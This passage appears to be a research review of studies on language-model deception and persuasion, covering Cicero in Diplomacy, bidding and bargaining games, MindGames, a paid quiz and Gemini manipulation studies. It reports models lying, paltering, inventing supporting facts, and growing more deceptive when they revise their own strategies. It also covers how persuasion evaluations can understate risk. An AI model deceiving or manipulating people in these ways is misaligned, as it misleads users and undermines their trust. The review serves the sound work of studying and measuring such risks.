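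In their example, England suggests that Germany move its fleet to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany attacks England in Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. For each of the seven countries, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The gap was smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

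### Lies, suspicions and broken promises

The messages tell a different story from the scores:

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Receiver suspected a lie | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 5.3% | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | – | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
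| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The paper gives the rates of deliberate lying as 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to people, but it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. The table divides each count by the messages sent to that kind of receiver. By this measure, people still lied to Cicero more often than to each other, but less than three times as often rather than six.

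People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke commitments about half as often as they did. People told each other 45 deliberate lies, and the receivers marked five of them as lies. Marking the same number of messages at random would have caught about three. Although Diplomacy is famous for betrayal, the receivers accepted 89% of the lies and 93% of the other messages, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

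The rates of broken commitments are less certain. A program translated each message into a structured description of the moves it mentioned, then compared these with the final orders. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and found that only 20 of the 39 broken commitments the program had flagged were real, and that it had missed eight others. It also could not detect false promises of friendship, which people often made. Cicero may have misled people in ways this measure doesn't capture.

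A player can also break a commitment without having intended to deceive, by making a promise sincerely and then changing plans. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception, because the listener is left with a false belief. In a sample from four games, senders marked 75 messages as lies and experts identified 16, but they agreed on only three. Some players had marked a promise as true and then broken it.

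### Who persuaded whom

The persuasion rates come from a small crossed design in which people and Cicero each tried to influence both people and Cicero. Both made an attempt in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded more often than Cicero with both kinds of listener. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people and 7.0% of its attempts to persuade copies of itself, so in this case games among copies of Cicero would have underestimated how persuasive it is to people.

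If model targets were always more credulous than people, we would expect the opposite. Cicero was probably harder to fool because a planner built to find strong moves chose its actions. An ordinary language model that chooses its moves after reading the conversation might be much easier to talk into a bad move.

Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded about half as often as human players' attempts. With roughly 560 attempts by Cicero and 180 by people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the attempts were independent. But people may have discounted Cicero's suggestions because they recognised it as a computer. Players guessed throughout which opponents were computers, and their average F-score (1 is perfect identification) rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The persuasion measure also includes honest advice, so it reflects general influence rather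 than skill at deception.

### How much the talking mattered

To see whether Cicero needed its messages to win, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which it held all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The three copies used one of these kinds of message, in 60 games each:

- Cicero's normal messages in English
- only the parts of its messages that concerned moves
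- random messages from old games between people.

The second kind worked best, but it gained a copy only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, gained it 2.8 more (2.0 to 3.6), 14 times as many.

This is good evidence that Cicero can play well without meaningful conversation, but weaker evidence about its games against people. Copies of Cicero rarely acted on each other's suggestions, so even excellent messages would have had little effect on them, while people were somewhat more responsive. As a next step, the researchers proposed a direct test in which Cicero would play people with its messages restricted.

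### Deception that brought models little advantage

In games among models, too, the side with the most reason to deceive can win without its lies making much difference. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, played every part. The impostors won most games, and won more often when there were more of them. Google's Gemini classified 91.2% of the players' deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods.

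The number of deceptive statements of each type did not predict which side won. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the impostors used deception to defend themselves rather than to win. The impostors equivocated more in games where the group ejected more players, but those games probably also had more meetings, and so more statements. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had nothing to hide, so Gemini's labels may partly reflect how vaguely Llama talks. The experiment also had no honest or silent impostors for comparison. Still, the result agrees with Mirakhor's finding that impostors' ratings in Among Us depend more on killing and surviving than on lowering suspicion.

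Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied a setting where words should matter more. Two models competed for a contract, each with a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o saw the private profiles and counted deceptive claims. The six bidding models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

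Some bidders had explicit permission to deceive, and others received no instruction about it. In a further stage, each model reviewed one session, drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Bidder | Turns containing deception | Bids won |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 48% | 6% |
| Permission to deceive | 67% | 7% |
| No instruction, after revising its strategy | 63% | 37% |
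| Permission to deceive, after revising its strategy | 76% | 41% |

Allowing deception made it much more frequent but hardly changed the win rate. When the bidders could question each other over several turns, allowing deception again increased it, and the reported win rate fell in six of seven pairings.

After the revision, the models deceived more and won far more often. Their written reflections show that the deception was often deliberate, and Gemini explicitly chose it 80% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that when models revise their own strategies, competition pushes them towards deception. But the amount of deception can't explain the higher win rate, because the second and third rows of the table show similar amounts of deception and very different win rates. The models may have learned to tell better lies or to write better bids.

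A comparison with honest bidders could settle this, but the experiment had no honest bidders. Ying and colleagues told some models to favour honesty when they revised their strategies, and Gemini then won every bid. But the auditor still found deception in about 40% of Gemini's turns, and Gemini made over five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for models that revised without guidance. The "honest" strategies worked less well in new scenarios, where Qwen won 67% of its bids with one of them and 100% with a strategy that favoured deception. GPT-4o judged all of these bids and had no way to check them, and a human client might have chosen differently.

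### Bargaining between models

Haggling over a price gives both sides a reason to lie. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1 gap is the surplus they divide. A seller who convinces the buyer that the rice cost $1.80 can keep most of the surplus.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain with copies of themselves over goods like these. In some games, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 2 for withholding information without lying. The average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, so the informed side usually made misleading but technically true statements. The uninformed side was slightly more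 trusting than neutral.

The informed side still got the worse deal with every model. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58% to 70% of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller took 62% to 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side gave way. Someone who read only the messages might have expected the informed side to win.

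Training a model for profit changed this. Qwen3-8B learned to move the price in its favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. But more aggressive offers may explain much of the gain. In one example where the same model had trained in both roles, its messages were as bland as before, but it made offers that the other side could not profitably accept.

False claims sometimes affect a model's decisions. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 seller made a false claim about its costs, and the GPT-5.1 buyer later used the claim to explain its decision. The buyer's explanation is more direct evidence of deception than the final price, but one example can't show how often this happens.

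The largest set of such negotiations is in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 models bargained over jobs, licences and the price of building work. GPT-5 compared each transcript with both sides' private instructions and counted false factual claims. In 3,270 deals over jobs and licences, the side that lied more did slightly better. A typical difference of about 0.6 lies per message went with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the surplus.

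Differences between models were much larger and did not correspond to how often they lied. In the price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 0.50 lies per message and took 42% of the surplus, whereas GPT-5 told 0.29 and took 63%. Ranking the models by profit would therefore be a poor way to tell which of them lied most.

### Bargaining with people

Few experiments have people bargain with language models and also record false statements. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 negotiated with students at the end of a business-school course on negotiation, but the published lie rates cover only the games between models.

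In 68 negotiations with students over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. However, it was always the buyer, and no pairs of people negotiated the same sale for comparison, so part of its advantage may have come from the role. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, with the roles balanced, GPT-5 took 46.2%, and the difference from the students' share could easily be chance. The students had just been coached on that kind of negotiation.

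GPT-5's results against models predicted its results against people better in price haggling than in the negotiations over jobs and licences. In haggling, it took 60% to 63% of the surplus against models, close to its share against the students. In the other negotiations, it took about 60% against models but only 46% against people. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were not identical.

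The researchers also tested GPT-5 with two added steps, one to track the state of the negotiation and one to plan the next message. In price negotiations with other models, these steps cut its false claims from 0.29 to 0.13 per message, while its share of the surplus fell only from 63% to 60%. Against the students, its share was 62% with the added steps and 58% without them, a difference that could be chance. If GPT-5 lied to the students about as often as it lied to models, it did at least as well against the students when it lied less.

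Other studies compare how people and models bargain but don't measure whether the models mislead people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o agents earned about as much as people in the same game, but they made concessions to get their offers accepted, whereas people held out for fairer exchanges. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, especially o4-mini, invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with model suppliers. The models behaved much like human suppliers but needed explicit guidance on the minimum profit to accept.

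Zhu and colleagues could count GPT-5's lies to people with the data they already have, since their method requires only a transcript and both sides' instructions. To find out whether the lies worked, they would also have to ask the students, before and after the talks, how much they thought the buyer was willing to pay.

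## Persuading a rational program and persuading people

When OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, had to find out for itself what a simple computer program knew and wanted, it persuaded the program to change its choice in only 6% of games. When people took the program's place, o3 succeeded in 51%. Testing against the program made o3 look much less dangerous to people than it is, whereas testing against a credulous model can make a deceiver look more dangerous than it is.

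*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared o3 with human persuaders in a game called MindGames. A persuader wins by telling the target some facts and withholding others.

### How the game works

The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, for instance on how to regulate language models. Each proposal increases, decreases or does not affect each of three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target knows only five. The persuader has eight messages, of at most 300 characters each, to persuade the target to support a particular proposal.

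The researchers chose the facts so that the target initially prefers one proposal (C) but would prefer another (B) if it knew everything. It will prefer the persuader's proposal (A) only if it learns two of the four missing facts without the other two, so the persuader fails if it reveals none of them or all of them.

In the paper's example, the target likes safety, speed and public trust. It doesn't know that A increases speed, that C decreases safety, or that B increases both speed and trust. Give a proposal one point for each effect the target likes and subtract one for each it dislikes. The rules then determine how far apart the proposals are, and if A starts at zero, the scores are:

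| Missing facts the target has learned | A | B | C | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed, C decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row A and C are tied, and the program stays with C because it preferred C first.

Random talk seldom works. If a persuader states *n* facts picked at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

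P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never mentioning either harmful fact. The bracket is the chance of mentioning both useful facts, given that every fact mentioned is one of the other seven. P reaches its maximum of 7.5% at *n* = 6.

The game has two versions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, so a single well-chosen message can win. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about these things. The program answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information. It believes every fact it hears and ignores all other arguments. GPT-4o picks out the facts and questions in each message, but a fixed rule makes the program's choice. The program is not a language model, so its resistance doesn't show that language models are hard to persuade.

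Moore and colleagues designed the hidden condition to test planning theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022), by Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman, points out that people use this ability to plan how to change others' thoughts and actions, as well as to predict them.

### Results with the program and with people

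In the first experiment, the target was the program. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned, and could earn $1 by choosing the best proposal for those values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The researchers didn't tell anyone during the game whether the other player was a person or o3.

| Target | Condition | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded | Games (o3 / human) |
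|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200 each |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% | about 200 each |
| People, assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43 / 44 |
| People, assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35 / 62 |
| People, own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23 / 57 |
| People, own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18 / 48 |

Both differences between o3 and the human persuaders are statistically significant when the target is the program. When the targets are people, o3 did better in all four comparisons, but only its leads in the revealed condition are significant. Its lead of 94% to 54% narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051) after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

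In the hidden condition, o3 did worse than human persuaders against the program but at least as well as they did against people. o3's success rate was 45 percentage points higher against people with assigned values than against the program, while the human persuaders' rate was only 5 points higher. The difference between these increases is very unlikely to be due to chance, although o3's 17-point lead against people is uncertain (95% interval −3 to 38, if the games were independent). A researcher who used only the program would have ranked o3 well below the human persuaders.

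### Exclusions and small groups

The results with people come from fewer than half of the completed games. Before reading any messages, each target said which proposal they preferred. If that proposal wasn't the best choice given their values and the facts they had, Moore and colleagues excluded the game. This removed 182 of 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third.

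The rule is reasonable because a target who has misread the instructions may already prefer the persuader's proposal. It also can't favour a persuader directly, because it depends on a choice made before the conversation. But it leaves an unusually careful group of targets, and in the third experiment it removed 75% of o3's games compared with 49% of the human persuaders' games. o3's remaining targets may therefore have differed from the human persuaders' remaining targets from the start, which would make any comparison between the persuaders less reliable.

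The most striking figure, 94%, comes from 17 successes in 18 games. Even if those games were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. The target was 100 games in each condition.

They also repeated the analysis with the excluded games put back in. o3's leads in the revealed condition remained significant in both experiments, and its lead in the hidden condition became significant for people with their own values. So there is fairly good evidence that o3 persuaded people at least as well as other people did, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

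### Why people were easier to persuade

To test whether people had changed their minds for the same reasons the program would, the researchers worked out how it would have responded to each conversation. In the hidden condition with assigned values, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of conversations, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. In the revealed condition, it would have done so in 17% of conversations when the persuader was o3 and in none when the persuader was a person.

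The 2% may be too low. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that stated a fact. In a live game, the program repeats the facts it has registered, so a persuader can notice an omission and try again. The persuaders in these conversations didn't get that feedback. Still, the gap between 2% and 51% is so large that such errors probably don't explain all of it.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has learned which kinds of argument tend to work, and persuades without modelling the target's mind to work out what that particular listener needs to hear. In the hidden condition against the program, human persuaders asked about its knowledge or preferences 6.1 times per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 times and disclosed 5.3 facts. With people playing assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 times per game but still persuaded half of them. Human persuaders also asked people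 far fewer questions than they asked the program.

There are other explanations, and several could be true together. One is that people volunteer information. A target who asks which option is best for the environment reveals a preference without being questioned, which makes the hidden condition more like the revealed one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used such hints to select the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too.

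People may also break ties in the persuader's favour. In the example, if the persuader says only that A increases speed, A and C tie. The program stays with C, but a person may see no harm in agreeing to A. In 20% of the games with assigned values, the target and the program would have made different choices that were equally good for the target, given the facts disclosed.

In another 19%, the person's choice was better than the program's once all nine facts were counted. The person never chose worse than the program. In the example, C is really worth 0 to the target and A is worth 1, so someone who agrees to A too readily still gains. Many of the people who gave way were therefore not making a mistake the program would have avoided.

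o3 sometimes tried to change what the target cared about, and sometimes relied on details that were not in the game. In a conversation about school lunches, o3 said that the target's preferred proposal would lead to 15–20% food waste. The game contained no information about waste, but the target later switched to o3's proposal. In another conversation, o3 told a target that 2% of an ocean-energy project's revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral.

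*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the game, says that persuaders cannot report false information. Yet o3 evidently invented supporting details when it talked to people. The 2026 experiments counted questions and disclosures but not inventions, so we don't know how many targets changed their minds because of invented details.

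The amount o3 said is a less convincing explanation for its success. Moore and colleagues suggest that when people used their own values, o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with facts. But their statistical analysis found no clear link between the number of facts disclosed and success in either experiment with people. When people were assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success.

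### Whether o3 could have modelled the target

o3's 6% against the program shows that it didn't find the right approach under the ordinary instructions. It is weaker evidence that o3 couldn't have done so. The 2025 experiments tested an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, which had a similar weakness. It beat people by 78% to 22% in the revealed condition, but did 11 percentage points worse than they did in the hidden one, mostly because it failed to ask what the target knew and wanted.

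Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions and ran 20 hidden games with each version. A hint that the model might ask questions did not help. But o1-preview succeeded in 60% of games after seeing an example of a successful one, and in 80% when it had to choose its moves from a fixed list of questions and disclosures. The model could use the answers once the example or the list led it to ask for them. Someone who wanted to mislead people with a model could supply the same kind of example.

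Newer models can also plan how to give someone a false belief. In an experiment in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), a model moved objects and directed simulated characters in and out of rooms so that each character saw only what the goal required. The goal might be for a character named Olivia to believe that a clock was still in the cupboard after the model had moved it.

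OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) completed about 80% of the tasks that involved a false belief, and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed just under half. Both people and models had more trouble producing false beliefs than true ones. The comparison with people is rough, because the 40 participants used a click-and-drag interface.

This result is consistent with o3's failure in the hidden condition. The characters obeyed every instruction, and the model could follow exactly what each of them had seen, much as a persuader can in the revealed condition of MindGames. Slater and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can plan around known beliefs, whereas o3 failed when it had to discover them. But their result makes it risky to assume that current models share o3's weakness.

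### Withholding facts and lying

Withholding a fact is not lying. In the example, a persuader can win with two statements, both true. But this can still be paltering, the psychologists' term for misleading people with true statements. If the target concludes that A is the best of the three proposals, it has a false belief, because B is better. On Park and colleagues' definition, a persuader who systematically produces such beliefs to win is deceiving the target. If the target concludes only that A looks best on the facts so far, its belief is true.

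The persuasion also often did the target no harm. In the example, the target moves from the worst proposal to the second best, which leaves it better off than if it had ignored the persuader but worse off than if an honest adviser had told it everything. In the second experiment, targets earned an average bonus of only $0.09, so they seldom chose the best proposal. But a target who resisted the persuader and stayed with C would have missed the bonus too.

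MindGames requires persuaders to withhold facts, so it can't show how often models would withhold them without that requirement. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4, three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. The instructions did not ask the model to hide anything.

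Models given a goal hardly ever left out facts. Their summaries still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But the goal changed how they presented those facts. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often than without a goal. All 12 models also described the facts in terms that suited the goal better, for instance by calling a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

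A check for missing or false facts would find little wrong with these summaries. MindGames may therefore have tested a form of misleading that models seldom use unprompted, and people's susceptibility to emphasis and wording could matter more in practice. However, the scores describe the text, not what readers came to believe, and a small language model judged the wording.

### What a low score against a program means for people

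If a developer considered a model safe to release when it persuaded the program in fewer than 10% of hidden games, o3 would pass, although it persuaded 43% to 51% of people in the same condition. The program responds only to relevant facts, so it can test whether a persuader can choose them, but not whether a model can persuade people through invented details, appeals to values or their willingness to agree.

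Failure against an artificial target therefore doesn't show that people are safe. Success is more informative, since it shows that the model has at least one method that works on a listener who follows the facts. That method could still fail on a person who distrusts the speaker or already knows the missing facts.

The implications of o3's success with people are also limited, because the proposals they chose from were fictional and at most a dollar was at stake. The results don't show how often a model could persuade someone to give up a correct answer for a false one.

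## Misleading people for stakes, and using simulated people instead

Language models can talk people out of correct answers, even when a wrong answer costs them money. In a quiz experiment, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to the wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders, who earned money when they succeeded. Experiments like this are expensive, so developers often test persuasion on a simulated person instead, which is a language model told to play the human target. Simulated people can be poor substitutes. In one test, repeating a bare claim swayed them more than GPT-5's arguments did.

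### A quiz with paid persuaders

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Claude.

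For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful" and that the partner could be a person or an AI, but not which. The rules barred them from searching the web or asking another AI.

| Persuader | Followed to the right answer | Followed to the wrong answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
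|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 85.13% | 35.36% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.61% | 45.67% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude led quiz takers to wrong answers 10.3 percentage points more often than human persuaders did (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8). But people who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so many who "followed" a persuader would have been wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice as much as human persuaders did (7.8 points).

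The second and fourth columns of the table differ by 6 to 7 points, though they should match, since someone who follows a persuader to the right answer has answered correctly. The paper must have scored the two measures differently. Claude is ahead of the human persuaders on both.

Claude's advantage came mostly from making people more willing to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. People could tell good advice from bad nearly as well with Claude (sensitivity, d′, was 1.32) as with human persuaders (about 1.42), but they leaned further towards accepting Claude's advice (the credulity measure, *c*, was −0.55, compared with −0.33 for human persuaders). Both measures take the share of people who followed good advice as the hit rate and the share who followed bad advice as the false-alarm rate. People did much better here than they usually do when judging whether a stranger is lying,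 probably because they already knew some of the answers.

Liu and colleagues searched the chats for the source of this advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote 14. Claude also used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point overall lead. This explanation is tentative because DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open model that the researchers tested later, used such words even more often but was less persuasive overall.

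### Why a known answer helps

Unlike a win in Werewolf, the outcome in the quiz is one person's answer to one question, and the experimenter knows which answer is false. The error rate among people who worked alone shows how often quiz takers would have been wrong without a persuader. Because the instructions were random, persuaders did not argue for wrong answers mainly on the hardest questions.

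A known answer also separates misleading someone from merely changing their mind. If a model persuades a person to support a new tax, we can't easily tell whether the person's new opinion is mistaken. If it persuades a person to give the wrong answer to a trivia question, we can. (The forecasting questions in the quiz are a partial exception, since nobody can check a prediction when making it.)

The measure still doesn't show that people believed Claude. An unsure quiz taker might follow a confident partner as a bet, without being convinced. That bet also did little harm on average. People who chatted with Claude scored only about 1.5 points below those who worked alone, because Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, and its help on those questions nearly made up for its harm on the others.

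### DeepSeek v3 and the fading effect

In a follow-up, the researchers randomly assigned new quiz takers to work alone or with DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Quiz takers answered 57.8% of questions correctly when DeepSeek argued for the wrong answer, compared with 75.3% when they worked alone. This 17.5-point drop is slightly larger than the drop with Claude, but because the questions were different, the result doesn't show that DeepSeek was better at misleading people.

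The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the people in the first study, using only the trivia and illusion questions that both studies included. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it and 28.2% of the time when a person did. When arguing for the right answer, DeepSeek and human persuaders did not differ significantly. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign quiz takers to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

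The models' influence faded as the quiz went on. At the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question, while human persuaders' success hardly changed. The decline was steepest when Claude argued for the wrong answer, at 1.58 points per question. If the decline was steady, people followed Claude to the wrong answer about 53% of the time on the first question and 39% on the tenth.

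One explanation is that people learned to distrust Claude after catching it in an error. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the overall rate at which they followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%). Quiz takers may also have tired of Claude's repetitive style. That should have made its good advice less persuasive too, but the good advice did not lose influence significantly. However, people followed the good advice so often that a small decline would be hard to detect.

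The warning that a partner's input might be unhelpful probably matters too, and people who aren't warned might be easier to mislead. But people may give up an answer to a trivia question more readily than a belief they have held for years. The human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, so the results don't show that Claude would outdo a practised con artist. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

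### Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people

Google DeepMind tested a more recent model on many more people, but did not ask them questions with known answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. The topics were public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, and a choice between two invented food supplements.

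Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that mostly favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

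The table shows what percentage of the people who started on the opposite side ended up on the side Gemini or the cards favoured. These figures are calculated from the paper's published counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini was clearly more persuasive than the cards on policy and finance. In the finance study, 60% to 62% of people who talked to Gemini staked part of a real bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Differences in donations and supplement purchases were small and not significant.

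These results are weak evidence about deception. A person who moves from opposing a policy to supporting it may have heard a good argument rather than being deceived. No group chatted with a version of Gemini that was only trying to help them decide, so part of Gemini's advantage over the cards may come from the conversation itself. In finance, for example, people could ask about details they didn't understand.

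Telling Gemini to manipulate people about policy made surprisingly little difference to the share who changed sides. Akbulut and colleagues used a model to judge Gemini's policy messages, and it flagged manipulative techniques in 30.3% of them with the instruction and 8.8% without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, but may not have caused it. In health, the instruction did increase the share who changed sides. But participants there also found Gemini more knowledgeable and engaging when it had the instruction, so it may have persuaded more of them by being a better conversationalist.

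Akbulut and colleagues mention earlier large experiments by Hackenburg and others, in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its messages were. If so, the number of manipulative phrases a model uses will be a poor predictor of how many people it can persuade.

Results from one country may not apply to another. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a simulated person that matched American participants well could still represent Indian participants poorly.

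### OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

OpenAI once used two tests in which a second model took the place of the person. In MakeMePay, one model tries to persuade another to hand over money. In MakeMeSay, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret codeword that the attacker isn't allowed to use. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model gave a MakeMeSay win rate of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1. These rates depend on the defender, just as win rates in Werewolf depend on the villagers. MakeMeSay also doesn't require the defender to believe anything false. Steering a conversation so that someone says "lemon" may take some of the same skills as deceiving them, but researchers would need an experiment with people to establish that.

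OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It did not replace these tests with a stricter measure of persuasion in its main risk ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but none for persuasion.

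### Simulated people compared with real ones

A simulated person is useful if it changes its mind about as much as a real one would. One that changes its mind too easily could still be useful for comparing how persuasive models are, as long as it ranks them in the same order as real people do.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested how closely simulated people's changes of mind match real ones, and whether different kinds of simulated person rank persuaders in the same order. They first had GPT-5 argue with real people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked them after each message how much they agreed with the claim. About half of the people they analysed barely changed their views. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partly back towards their original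 views.

They then built three kinds of simulated person:

- The plain version was a language model told to play a person with a given starting belief.
- The informed version also received a description of how the claim related to other beliefs.
- The Bayesian version kept its beliefs in a network of linked probabilities. A language model split each message into separate arguments, a fixed rule updated the probabilities, and the language model wrote a reply to match.

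The researchers tested whether these simulated people resisted empty persuasion by using a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. It moved the plain version 7.6 points more on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did, and the informed version 9.8 points more. One plain simulated person initially agreed only 3% that governments should have the right to censor the internet. Agreement stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92% after repetition alone.

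The naive persuader moved the Bayesian version 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did. This is partly by design, because the Bayesian version's rule weighs each argument by its relevance and strength. The naive persuader wasn't tested on real people, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have moved them. But it would be surprising if repeating a sentence persuaded people more than arguing with them.

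The ranking of persuaders also depended on the simulated person. The researchers compared the naive persuader with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The naive persuader came second of six against the plain version, first against the informed version and last against the Bayesian one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also did much worse against the Bayesian version than against the other two. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than its competitors by changing the simulated person.

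We can't tell from this which ranking is closest to the human one, because GPT-5 was the only persuader that real people faced. Researchers would need to test several persuaders on both real and simulated people. A 2024 study by Khan and colleagues set a precedent by having model judges and human judges hear the same misleading advisers.

The three versions were almost equally good at predicting how much people's beliefs would change. Using 76 people's answers about one claim, the researchers matched each simulated person with real people who had similar starting beliefs. The average error was between 14.3 and 14.5 points for all three versions, compared with 15.1 for using another real person as the prediction. So a simulated person can predict the effect of one strong persuader reasonably well and still be far too easily moved by a poor one.

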